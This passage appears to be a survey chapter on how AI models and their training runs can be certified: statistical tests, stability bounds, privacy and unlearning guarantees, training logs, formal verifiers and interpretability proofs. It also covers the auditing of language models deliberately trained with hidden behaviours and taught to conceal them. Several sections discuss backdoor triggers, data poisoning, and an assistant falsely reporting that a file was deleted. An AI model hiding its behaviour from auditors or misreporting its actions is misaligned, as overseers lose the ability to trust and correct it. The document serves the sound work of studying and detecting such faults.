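| Guarantee | What stays fixed | What is random |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | one finished model | test inputs |
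| Stability bound | the training algorithm | training examples |
| Sampled requirements | one finished model | requirements, and inputs for each |
| Simulated environments | the training algorithm | whole environments, including their training data |

In *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, Luo and Barber (2024) distinguish the risk of a model from the risk of an algorithm. A model's risk is its average loss on new inputs. An algorithm's risk is the average risk of the models it produces, taken over all the training sets and seeds it might receive. If an algorithm produces a model with a 1 per cent error rate from nine training sets in ten, and one with a 41 per cent error rate from the tenth, its risk is 5 per cent, even though it never produces a model with that error rate. People often confuse the two quantities. Luo and Barber observe that researchers will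 write that a method such as logistic regression "performs well on this problem" when they have tested only one model it produced.

A held-out test measures the risk of the model. A certifier takes the finished model, draws fresh test cases and counts the errors. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the true error rate is, with 95 per cent confidence, no higher than the observed rate plus

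√(ln 20 / 2n)

where n is the number of cases. With 10,000 cases the margin is about 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points. A model that gets 3 per cent of them wrong therefore has a true error rate below about 4.2 per cent. The formula takes no account of the model's size or of how anyone trained it, so it applies equally to four weights and four hundred billion. To halve the margin, the certifier needs four times as many cases.

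If the model makes no errors, a more exact calculation puts the true error rate below about 0.03 per cent. A service that handles a million requests a day could still fail about 300 times a day.

The guarantee holds only if nobody uses the test cases to choose or adjust the model, and the cases are drawn independently from the situations in which people will use it. For example, if a two-input model is tested on 10,000 cases in which the two inputs are equal, the resulting bound would not cover what the model does with (1, −1).

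A stability bound relies on a property of the training algorithm. An algorithm is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the resulting model's loss on any input. For example, an algorithm that takes n numbers between 0 and 1 and predicts their average is very stable, since replacing one number moves the prediction by at most 1/n. If an algorithm is stable enough, then for most training sets it might receive, say 95 per cent of them, the model's average loss on new inputs will be close to its average loss on the training examples. The developer doesn't have to set data aside for testing, and the same bound applies when the developer retrains on new data from the same source, whereas a held-out test result applies only to the model tested.

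The 5 per cent in a stability bound refers to the chance of an unlucky training set. If the training set was unlucky, the developer has a bad model, and repeating the argument won't reveal it. After an unlucky held-out test, a second test with fresh cases would very probably expose the problem.

Someone also has to prove that the algorithm is stable. Luo and Barber consider testers who can run an algorithm as often as they like but can't read its code. These testers can't work out the greatest harm that one extra training example could do, because they would have to retrain the model for every possible example. Someone who reads the code can at least attempt a proof, so a readable training algorithm helps here. But readability may not be enough for a deep network. Koh and Liang's experiment, in which an invisible change to a single training image could flip a prediction, suggests that some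 of these networks are not very stable.

Luo and Barber prove more generally that testers who can't read an algorithm's code can't reliably establish that it has low risk unless they have many times more data than one training run uses. A developer who trains on most of the available text can't get nearly that much. Luo and Barber also show that assuming the algorithm is stable doesn't help unless it is so stable that it produces practically the same model from every training set. In that case, testing one model is nearly the same as testing the algorithm.

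Luo and Barber's framework lets testers examine a finished model in as much detail as they like, and even find its greatest loss on any input. Luo and Barber justify this by saying that a complex algorithm often produces a simple model, such as a linear one. In deep learning, a simple algorithm usually produces a complex model. Their claim that the model is easy to judge and the algorithm hard therefore holds for average error, but not for every property a certifier might care about.

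### Sampling the requirements

Both bounds concern an average loss, and a model with a low average loss can still have a serious fault. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. Model A predicts human steering slightly better than model B on wide, empty roads, but much worse when a hazard appears. Because hazards are rare, A can still have the lower average loss.

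The proposed remedy is to replace the single score with a large family of requirements. Each requirement has its own loss, range of situations and limit on the average loss. One might measure collisions in only hazardous scenes, and another might cover stop signs, which many human drivers roll through. Once a model meets a requirement, doing better on it brings no further benefit, so extra skill on wide roads can't make up for collisions. The goal is to minimise the probability that the model violates a requirement drawn at random from the family.

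This changes what a test can show. The certifier takes a fixed model, draws requirements that its developers did not use in training, and finds out whether it meets them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove how many the certifier needs in order to estimate, to within ε and with probability 1 − δ, how much worse the model does on the whole family than on the training requirements. Their simplest method takes about

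8 ln(4/δ) / ε² fresh requirements, with 1/ε inputs for each

For an ε of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, that is about 3,500 requirements with ten inputs each. The estimate is rougher than it looks, because the method squares the amount by which a loss exceeds its limit. A model whose loss exceeded the limit by 0.3 on every fresh requirement, on a scale from 0 to 1, would score only 0.09. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises the number of requirements to about 350,000. A more elaborate method in the same paper needs fewer inputs in total.

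People would have to write all those requirements, or something that generates them, and the family of requirements would have to represent what people actually want. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue, reasonably, that many narrow requirements are easier to write than one loss that covers everything, but they say that choosing requirements that faithfully capture people's intentions remains an open problem.

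### Testing the process in simulated worlds

Adam Kalai, who works on safety at OpenAI, suggests applying statistical testing to the training procedure itself. In a short talk, *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models* (Kalai, 2025), he argues that finished models may become too hard to evaluate, particularly if they are superintelligent. He would instead evaluate the "alignment process", the code that produces a trained and aligned model. He stresses that a person wrote this code, unlike the weights. He had no paper on the proposal at the time, though he based it loosely on one from 2021.

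The proposal needs a large collection of simulated environments, each with its own synthetic training data, simulated people and a small program that checks whether the outcome counts as a failure. In each environment, the evaluator runs the training process from the beginning, continues the simulation with the resulting model in it, and applies the failure test. The test can cover any failure its author chooses, from unfair decisions to an AI taking control. Kalai thinks this would give a practical meaning to a principle like "don't kill everyone", which is hard to test on a real system. A simulation can also show long-term consequences that would be too dangerous to test in reality.

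If the environments are independent draws from some distribution, the arithmetic is simple. Suppose the process fails in at least 1 per cent of environments. The chance that it gets through 299 of them without failing is then at most

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

If training failed in 1 per cent of environments, the probability of 299 clean runs in independently drawn environments would be 0.99^299, or just under 5 per cent. So 299 clean runs support a failure rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Nobody has to understand the process or any of the 299 models to get this result. It holds "for nearly all environments drawn in this way", whereas Leroy's holds "for every source program".

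Each of those runs is a complete training run, and Kalai acknowledges that the proposal is expensive and that its efficiency needs work. Developers would be tempted to use much smaller models in the simulations, but then the 299 runs would be evidence about a small version of the process rather than the full-size version used in the real run. A 1 per cent chance is also far too high for the worst failures he mentions. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, the evaluator would need 29,956 runs without a failure. If a run fails and the developers change the process in response, they have a new process, so the count has to start again with environments they haven't used for tuning.

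The most serious difficulty, which Kalai himself raises, is that people care about the real world, not simulations. The guarantee covers further draws from the same distribution, so it extends to reality only if the real world is a plausible draw from that distribution. Kalai doesn't claim to know how to construct such a distribution. He argues that a broad range of simulations is better than a single careful one, because an evaluator who simulates only one world and gets it wrong has no guarantee. He compares this to testing a treatment on many people, or even many animals, before he takes it himself.

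A broad range of environments should catch more problems, but only those that the differences between environments expose. If every simulated world had placed the coin at the right-hand end of the level, the CoinRun training process would have passed all 299 runs.

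## Which claims can be certified only from the training process?

The one-weight model ends up with a weight of 3 whether it trains on an input of 2 with a correct output of 6 or an input of 1 with a correct output of 3. Someone who has only the finished model can work out everything it will ever do but can't tell which example it learned from. Many questions about a model's past likewise require evidence about the training algorithm or the training run, such as whether a developer used a patient's hospital records or whether a competitor's training data included the test questions.

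### Differential privacy

Suppose a survey asks people whether they have ever cheated on their taxes. To protect them, it has each person give the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer with probability 1/4. Someone who has cheated is then three times as likely to answer "yes" as someone who hasn't, so a "yes" is some evidence of cheating but far from proof.

Differential privacy extends this idea to any calculation on a dataset. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, give the standard definition. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets A and B that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

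P(M(A) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(B) ∈ S) + δ

The probabilities come from the algorithm's own random choices. The number ε limits how far one record can shift the odds of any result, and δ allows a small probability of failure. For the survey, δ is 0 and ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

A single recorded "yes" has no ε of its own, since other procedures can produce the same "yes" as the survey without having the same ε. A procedure that writes down "yes" whatever the person says has an ε of 0, because it ignores the data. A procedure that always writes down the truth can't satisfy the formula for any ε if δ is 0.

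The same is true of a trained model. Here M is the training algorithm, and its output is a set of weights. The formula compares how likely M was to produce those weights from each of two different datasets, and nobody can determine either probability from the weights. Developers usually obtain the guarantee by adding random noise during training.

The privacy guarantee requires the noise to stay secret. Once somebody knows the seed, training is a deterministic function of the data. Suppose changing one record in dataset A changes the weights, and let S contain only the weights that A produces. Then the left side of the formula is 1 and the right side is δ, so the formula holds only if δ is 1, which guarantees nothing. A sceptic needs the seed to repeat a run, but publishing the seed of a private run would undo its privacy.

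Tests on a finished model can still provide evidence against a claim of privacy. If a model outputs a telephone number that appeared in only one training record, the algorithm was very probably not private to any useful degree. But a model may pass such tests by chance or because the tester asked the wrong questions, so passing does not prove that the algorithm was private.

### Unlearning

European data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased, and a model may have memorised some of it. The developer can delete the data and retrain from scratch, which researchers call exact unlearning. This takes a lot of computation for a large network. A less demanding version splits the data into separate parts and trains a model on each, so an erasure request means retraining only one model. With ten equal parts, retraining takes about a tenth of the computation, though each model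 learns from less data.

Approximate unlearning avoids retraining by changing the weights directly. One method records how much each example moved the weights during training and later subtracts that amount. Researchers have often judged such methods by how close the resulting weights are to a retrained model's.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) that closeness of weights can't define unlearning. By that definition, a model has unlearned an example if training without the example could have produced the same weights. Suppose the one-weight model has trained on both examples above, and the person who supplied the second wants it removed. The developer can reply that the first example alone would also have given a weight of 3, and leave the model as it is. By the definition, the model had unlearned the second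 example before anyone asked, even though it had trained on that example.

Large networks have the same problem. Thudi and colleagues prove that, under stochastic gradient descent on small batches of data, some datasets with no examples in common can produce nearly the same weights through nearly the same checkpoints. They conclude that unlearning is "only well-defined at the algorithmic level", and compare this to differential privacy. To support a claim of unlearning, a developer needs a procedure known to remove an example's influence, as well as evidence that outsiders can scrutinize to check that the procedure was carried out.

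The proof establishes only that some other dataset, without the person's data, could lead to the same weights, and it may be a dataset that nobody would ever collect. The argument that the person has lost nothing if the weights would have been the same without the data is convincing for a model with one weight, but not for a network that recites a patient's record. Even if some contrived dataset without the record could have produced the same network, that is no comfort to the patient.

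Definitions that compare probabilities avoid this difficulty. In certified unlearning, the developer proves that the distribution of models after unlearning is close to the distribution after retraining. Sosnin and colleagues note that differentially private training provides such a guarantee automatically, though it often makes the model perform much worse. These guarantees are about algorithms. Thudi and colleagues accept that they are rigorous but add that somebody still has to verify that the developer ran the certified algorithm.

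### Checking a claim about a run

The simplest way to verify a training run is to repeat it. Anyone can do that with microgpt, but few outsiders could afford to do it with a large model.

In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed a method that needs less computation, called proof of learning. As Thudi and colleagues describe it, the developer keeps a log of checkpoints, the data used at each step and the settings. A verifier picks a step, starts from the checkpoint before it, repeats the update and measures how far the result is from the next checkpoint. The verifier has to tolerate small rounding differences between machines, so the check establishes only that the step is plausible.

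Jia and colleagues designed the method for disputes over stolen models, where a thief who has only the final weights would find it very hard to produce a plausible training history. But a developer under audit wrote the log, and Thudi and colleagues argue that such a log is not sufficient evidence of unlearning. Logs also require a lot of storage. At four bytes per weight, one checkpoint of a model with 2 billion weights takes about 8 gigabytes, so saving every step of a 100,000-step run would take about 800 terabytes.

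Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, replace most of the saved checkpoints with short fingerprints, recorded while the run is in progress. At each update, a program running alongside the training code does the following:

1. It records fingerprints of the weights, the optimiser's internal state and the batch of data.
2. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new weights and state.
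3. It uses these records to make a random draw that selects about 1 per cent of updates for checking. The trainer can't know the result before committing to the update.
4. If the draw selects the update, the program repeats it from the saved state, using the update rule that the trainer declared at the start, and compares the results.
5. It signs the record and links it to the previous one, so that any later edit breaks the chain.

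The program fingerprints the weights by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed set of random directions and condensing the results into a short code. A verifier can later apply the same calculation to a published model and look for its code in the chain. The data fingerprints let a verifier check whether a particular passage was in the training data. If the trainer discloses the data, the verifier can also confirm that a passage was absent, which would settle whether the training data included the test questions. A developer with a legal duty to document its training data could use the same record to support its documentation.

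If a check always exposes a false update, the chance that k false updates all go undetected is 0.99ᵏ. A single false update therefore has a 99 per cent chance of going undetected. The chance falls just below 5 per cent for 299 false updates, the same number as in Kalai's simulated worlds, and to about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000. An aborted run counts as a failure, so a trainer can't keep restarting until the checks miss every false update.

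Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. In the largest test, which trained a model with 2.02 billion weights on two processors, the system increased training time by at most 19 per cent and memory use by at most 11 per cent. When it checked 1 per cent of updates, it almost always detected added, removed and substituted data in amounts that earlier research suggests are large enough to poison a model. An earlier statistical method, which looks for signs that a model has recently seen certain text, did poorly at detecting added data, because a model trained on extra data can still show every sign of having seen the declared data.

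The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. It has to cover the worst possible false update, and the chance of detection it guarantees depends on the share of weights that such an update must alter. If that share is 1,000 out of 2 billion, the guaranteed chance of catching one false update is about 1 in 200 million. Liu and Sharma also tried to alter a trained model without detection, and the fingerprint exposed every attempt they report. That is encouraging, but the model had only 100 million weights, and other people may find better attacks.

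The system also depends on the program that signs the records, which runs on the trainer's own machine in a scrambled form. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge, copy or modify it. Cryptographic proofs could replace this assumption but would slow the system down. The verifier also needs the starting weights, since a trainer could otherwise begin from a model already trained on undeclared data. The system measures the size of the update program because a large enough program could contain such data too.

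A valid record establishes that the run used the declared update rule and data, but not that the rule computes the right gradient. Proofs such as Certigrad's address the gradient's correctness.

### Testing a model together with its data

A developer who wants to keep the training data private can use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that somebody did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. In principle this works for an entire training run. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the proof would take 118,671 hours, more than 13 years, for VGG-11, an image classifier that is small by current standards. They extrapolated this from published figures for an earlier system and did not run the proof.

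Tan and colleagues propose a test that needs much less computation and looks for signs that something went wrong in training. It measures sharpness, which is how much the loss would rise if the weights moved a short distance in the worst direction. The tester takes a random batch of 8 or 16 training examples, measures the sharpness on that batch, and moves the weights by one small step of a training method that seeks out flat regions of the loss. After five or ten rounds with fresh batches, the tester calculates how much the sharpness readings fluctuated relative to the loss. They call the result directional sharpness. A low score means that the model stayed in a flat region.

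The batches are small because faults can cancel out in a large average. Suppose half the training examples give the loss a slope of 1 along some weight and the other half a slope of −1. The average slope over the whole dataset is zero, so the loss looks flat, but a batch of one example always has a slope of size 1. Tan and colleagues prove that the difference between the full-dataset and small-batch measurements grows as the batches shrink and as the examples' slopes differ more.

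They then compared pairs of image classifiers that had almost the same accuracy on the test a verifier would naturally use. One model in each pair was sound and the other had a known fault. The table gives the faulty model's score divided by the sound model's, so a value of 1 means that both models scored the same on that measure.

| Fault | Directional sharpness | Ordinary sharpness on all the data |
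|---|---|---|
| 10% of training labels were wrong | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| A coloured square in the training images gave away the label | 11.9 | 1.0 |
| 1% of training images contained a hidden trigger | 16.4 | 1.7 |
| The model lost accuracy when compressed | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| The test set was too small to expose wrong labels | 3.5 | 1.8 |

A tester with the training data can calculate the score in about a fifth of a second, less time than it takes to measure accuracy on the full test set. A zero-knowledge proof of the score for VGG-11 would take about 89 minutes, also by extrapolation, which is roughly 1/80,000 of the estimate for the whole run.

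This certificate covers a combination of weights and data, since the same weights would get a different score with a different dataset. The verifier therefore needs to know that the dataset is genuine, which Tan and colleagues assume. A record like Liu and Sharma's might provide evidence that it is.

A high score doesn't prove wrongdoing. In the fourth row, the "faulty" model came from ordinary stochastic gradient descent, and the sound one came from the method that favors flat regions. In another comparison of the same two methods, the model from ordinary training scored 5.7 and the other scored 1.1. A verifier who rejected every high score would reject a lot of honest work.

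A low score doesn't rule out a fault either. A model with a hidden trigger may misbehave only on inputs unlike anything in the training data, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the model and data alone may contain no sign of it. The zero-knowledge proof establishes that the developer calculated the score correctly. The evidence linking the score to the model's quality comes from experiments, mostly with small image classifiers.

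### Bounding the models that altered data could produce

Abstract Gradient Training, developed by Sosnin and colleagues, places limits on what the finished model can be by analysing the training procedure. It calculates a region that contains every set of weights training could have reached if the training data had differed within stated bounds.

The one-weight model shows how this works. With an input of 2, a correct output of y and a learning rate of 0.05, each step of gradient descent is

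w(new) = 0.6 × w(old) + 0.2 × y

Suppose the correct output is 6, but an attacker may have altered it by up to 0.1 in either direction. From a starting weight of 1, the first step gives a weight between 1.78 and 1.82, and the second gives one between 2.248 and 2.312. With more steps, the range approaches 2.95 to 3.05. The finished model's output for an input of 10 will therefore be between about 29.5 and 30.5, whatever the attacker did within that limit.

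Exact ranges for a network are too hard to calculate, so Sosnin and colleagues calculate wider ranges that are certain to contain them. Like Leroy's validators, their method is sound but incomplete, meaning that it never certifies a false claim but may fail to certify a true one.

The cost of this caution can be high. In the usual form of the update, the old weight appears twice, once by itself and once inside the gradient:

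w(new) = w(old) − 0.2 × (2 × w(old) − y)

Simple interval arithmetic treats the two appearances as if they could have different values. Each step then multiplies the width of the range by 1.4 before adding 0.04, when it should multiply the width by 0.6. After 20 steps the calculated range is about 84 wide, although the true range is only about 0.1 wide. Sosnin and colleagues use interval arithmetic too, but also develop tighter methods based on mathematical optimisation.

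A narrow enough range can support several of the claims in this section. If every model in the range gives a patient the same diagnosis, no permitted tampering with the data could have changed it. If the permitted change is removing one person's record, the same agreement shows that this person's data made no difference to the diagnosis. The calculation can also reduce the noise needed to keep a model's predictions private, because a prediction that hardly depends on any one record needs less noise to hide that dependence.

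The guarantee is relative to the original data. Adding or removing a few patients would hardly have changed the pneumonia model's dangerous prediction about asthma, so a certificate of stability would have covered that prediction as well as the good ones.

### When nobody knows whether the recipe is safe

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building verification into the chips used for training. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which would issue signed receipts for the data the chip processed and what it did with that data. By adding up the receipts, a developer could show how much computing went into a model. If the receipts accounted for all the capacity of its data centres, the developer could also show that it had not trained any model with more computing than an agreed limit, which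 nobody could establish by studying the models it released.

A limit on computing is easy to state and count. Using a training record to show that a model is safe is much harder, because it requires showing both that the run followed a certain recipe and that models made by this recipe meet the specification. All the records described above support only the first premise.

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that verifying whether a developer used reinforcement learning on a model "may not be very useful" by itself. They hope research will establish how safety depends on particular architectures and training methods, which would make such checks more valuable. They also warn that some ideas of a "safe" model may be too imprecise for any chip to check automatically. In that case, the developer could show the detailed receipts to a human inspector under controlled conditions, but the inspector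 would still have to know what to look for.

In Betley and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on insecure code became misaligned. A perfect record of that training run would have confirmed the starting model, the update rule and every example, but an inspector reading it before the result was known would have had little reason to expect anything worse than bad code. An inspector who knows the result could now search a training record for similar data and ask for further tests on the model.

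## What can be certified by examining the finished model?

For the one-weight model, anyone can work out the range of possible outputs from the final weight alone. For networks, researchers use a program called a verifier, which needs the finished network, a set of inputs and a statement of which outputs must never occur. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) writes the task as a single condition:

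for every x in X, f(x) is not in S

f is the network, X is the set of inputs and S is the set of unsafe outputs. For an image classifier, X might contain every image that differs from a given photograph of a stop sign by at most a small amount in each pixel, and S might contain every label except "stop sign". The verifier may prove the condition, find a counterexample (an input in X whose output is in S) or run out of time. A proof covers every input in X, usually infinitely many, whereas testing on held-out data only gives a bound on how often errors occur.

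### A proof for two neurons

Suppose a network has one input, x, and two neurons. The first outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The second outputs −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. Both are ReLUs, a very common type of neuron that replaces negative values with 0. The network adds the two outputs, so it returns the absolute value of x. The specification is that for every x from −1 to 1, the output is at most 1.5.

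The simplest method carries ranges forward through the network. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the sum of the two lies between 0 and 2. The claim is true, but this range is too wide to prove it. The calculation allows both neurons to output 1 at once, which can't happen because they receive the same x. Sosnin and colleagues' ranges for the weights were too wide for a similar reason.

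Splitting the inputs into two cases proves the claim. If x is between −1 and 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second at most 1, so the sum is at most 1. If x is between 0 and 1, the second neuron outputs 0 and the first at most 1, so the sum is again at most 1. If the specification had been "at most 0.9", no amount of splitting would have proved it, and a good verifier would have returned a counterexample such as x = 1.

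Each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so a method that was fast for every network would also lead to fast methods for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Their program, also called Reluplex, avoids most of the cases in practice by splitting on a neuron only when it has to. Often, after it had split on about a tenth of the neurons, the ranges determined which case applied to each of the others.

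### What verifiers have proved

Before Reluplex, specialised verifiers could handle only networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks with 300 neurons each, prototypes for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to "strong right". Engineers had certified earlier versions of the system by running 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations can't rule out faults in situations they don't cover.

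Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. It proved another property for 41 networks in about four and a half days of computing, and timed out on the remaining four. One counterexample confirmed a fault that simulations had shown, and the developers planned to retrain the affected network.

Reluplex also found that 35 of 36 networks broke a rule that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score for distant, much slower aircraft. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, which may not have been "clear of conflict". The verifier's result was correct, but the rule was unnecessary. The rules also cover only the networks' advice, and Katz and colleagues leave for future work the proof that aircraft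 following it will not collide.

Verifiers now compete every year on shared problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight participating teams. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports eleven. The collision-avoidance networks are still among the problems, but a verifier now has less than two minutes for each property. In the main track, the winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. The networks vary greatly in size.

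| Network | Weights | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The simulated drone remains stable from a range of states |
| Sentence filter | about 4,000 | The label stays the same throughout a region around a sentence |
| Collision avoidance | about 13,000 | The advice follows set rules |
| Vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives small changes to every pixel |
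| Photograph classifier (100 classes) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The label survives small changes to every pixel |
| Large photograph classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to one or more pixels, up to the whole image |

A network can be included in the competition even if verifiers can't handle it. Researchers propose the problems, often after removing the easy cases, and the competing teams vote on which ones belong in the main track. The vision transformers are related to modern language models, but their designers shrank them to two or three layers and replaced one standard component to make verification feasible. These transformers classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

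Developers can also train a network to make proofs about it easier. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained this way. One classifies 83.5 per cent of test images correctly, and for 66.0 per cent α,β-CROWN could prove that the network is right and that changing pixel values by up to 2/255 cannot alter its answer. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures are 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. So a stronger guarantee comes with much lower accuracy on unaltered images. Even with this training, about 5 per cent of 60,000 verification attempts on the six networks were unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

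A certifier also has to consider whether the verifier is correct. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one, yet the organisers counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples from the program that came fourth, and one from the winner. Some problems were designed with a known answer, which can expose a verifier that "proves" something false. Rounding is another source of error, because verifiers mostly reason about exact numbers, while networks run on rounded ones. George and colleagues cite work from 2020 that exploited rounding errors to refute claims of robustness. Ladner and colleagues specified the exact software for testing counterexamples, but concede that this can't settle borderline cases for every other system. In the longer term, they want verifiers to supply proofs that a separate program can check. TorchLean already checks certificates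 for some networks.

### Why "does not deceive" is not yet a specification

The sentence filter comes closest to the behaviour of a chatbot. One version detects when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human, so that a larger system can respond truthfully. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which the small filter then classifies. The researchers reworded each sentence several ways, drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting lists, and used verifiers to try to prove that the filter gives the right label everywhere in the box. Such a proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the lists. A question worded in a way the researchers didn't think of may produce a list outside the box.

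Working directly with text is harder because sentences don't form a box. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ inputs of ten tokens. A verifier that can only run the model and check its outputs might have to try them all. A proof is practical only if the inputs have a structure the verifier can exploit, such as a pattern that generates all of them.

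Deception also has no suitable set S of unsafe outputs. Suppose an AI assistant tells its user, "I have deleted the file." The sentence may be true. It may be an honest mistake, if the deletion failed and the assistant received no error message. Or it may be a lie, if the assistant received an error message and reported success anyway. The words are the same in all three cases, so a list of forbidden sentences can't distinguish them.

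Adding the state of the file to the specification would identify the false statements, but not which of them were deceptive. To identify the deceptive ones, the specification would have to refer to what information the model had and how it used it to produce the answer. Someone writing that specification would need to know which numbers inside the network represent the failed deletion. That is a question for interpretability, and a verifier can't be used on it until a person has turned it into a precise condition.

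A developer could write a narrower specification, such as one requiring the model to report the error message whenever a prompt from a given family includes it. A verifier might one day prove that the model always meets this specification, but the same model could still deceive its user about something else.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Interpretability can help with verification even when the specification is simple. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are only 16,777,216 possible inputs, so they could run each model on all of them. The average accuracy across 151 seeds was 99.92 per cent.

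They then analyzed how one model worked. Its attention component gives more weight to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up. The model then copies the number with the most weight to the output. The order of the four numbers hardly matters. The same explanation fitted the models from the other seeds.

If the explanation is right, a proof can skip most inputs. One proof covers only sequences with at most three different numbers and uses the worst case for how the order of the numbers affects the result. Shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation.

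| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Split the model into its main parts and check each one | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also use the explanation of how the parts work | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong. Each proof method comes with a mathematical argument that, for any model of this design, the number it calculates is no higher than the model's real accuracy. If researchers have misunderstood the model, they get a disappointingly low number rather than a false guarantee. This addresses one difficulty in Flint's account of design, that an inspector who relied on an inaccurate story about a model would not know when the story was wrong. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to judge explanations, since a more faithful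 explanation should give a shorter proof or a tighter bound on accuracy.

The guaranteed accuracy falls because no explanation covers everything in the weights. Some of what remains looks like noise, and a proof must hold even if that noise does as much harm as possible. Suppose ten parts of a model each contribute an unexplained error of 0.1, either positive or negative. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.3. But unless the proof rules out all ten errors having the same sign, its bound must allow for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up as a key obstacle to compact proofs, and it is likely to be worse in a model with many layers.

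They also prove a lower bound on average accuracy. A guarantee of 95.31 per cent allows wrong answers on up to about 787,000 of the possible inputs and doesn't identify which ones. The method would work for any score that can be stated formally, which again excludes deception.

Researchers have begun to apply similar ideas to language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that findings about a single input hold for every input in a small neighbourhood around it. The models it tests include a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, for which it certifies claims about the attention in individual layers. This model is far larger than those Gross and colleagues used, but a claim about one layer near a few inputs is much weaker than a bound on the whole model's performance.

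### Searching for behaviour that somebody has hidden

Without a specification, people can still investigate a model and report what they find. To measure how well this works, researchers can deliberately give a model a hidden fault and see whether an investigator finds it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion weights. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation.

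They produced four versions of each behaviour by combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of teaching the model to conceal it. Some models learned the behaviour from transcripts of an assistant showing it. Others learned it from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown it. All the models were then trained not to disclose the behaviour when questioned. The stronger form of this training penalised answers that gave the behaviour away, while the weaker form only supplied examples of answers that didn't.

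The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could talk to the target model and, in most experiments, use an extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each combination of tool and target 16 times.

With conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used a second language model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Another successful tool had the target write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Sheshadri and colleagues took this idea from auditing work by Marks and colleagues (2025).

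Tools that read or altered the target's internal activity did less well, which is discouraging for a certifier who hopes that access to the weights will reveal what conversation does not. For models trained on documents with the weaker form of concealment, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. For models trained on transcripts, they made little difference. One tool, meant to push the target towards honesty, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent.

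The fault may lie partly with the investigator, and a more capable one might do better with the same tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence when tested separately but didn't improve the investigating agent's results. The agent sometimes hardly used a tool, couldn't tell the useful evidence from the noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis.

The success rate also depended on how the target had been trained. Against models trained on documents, the best tool succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs, even with the stronger form of concealment. Against models trained on transcripts, its advantage over plain conversation was modest and largely disappeared with the stronger concealment. A certifier would therefore need to know something about how an unfamiliar model was trained to judge which of these success rates is relevant.

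Detection also depended on the behaviour. Using conversation alone, the investigator found the animal welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17. When Sheshadri and colleagues also gave the investigator summaries from a separate automated auditor, it found the animal welfare behaviour in 37 runs and the deference in 41. An auditor's failure to find anything is therefore much better evidence against some faults than against others. Every target had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the investigator would wrongly report one in a sound model.

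### Understanding a part and ruling out a fault anywhere

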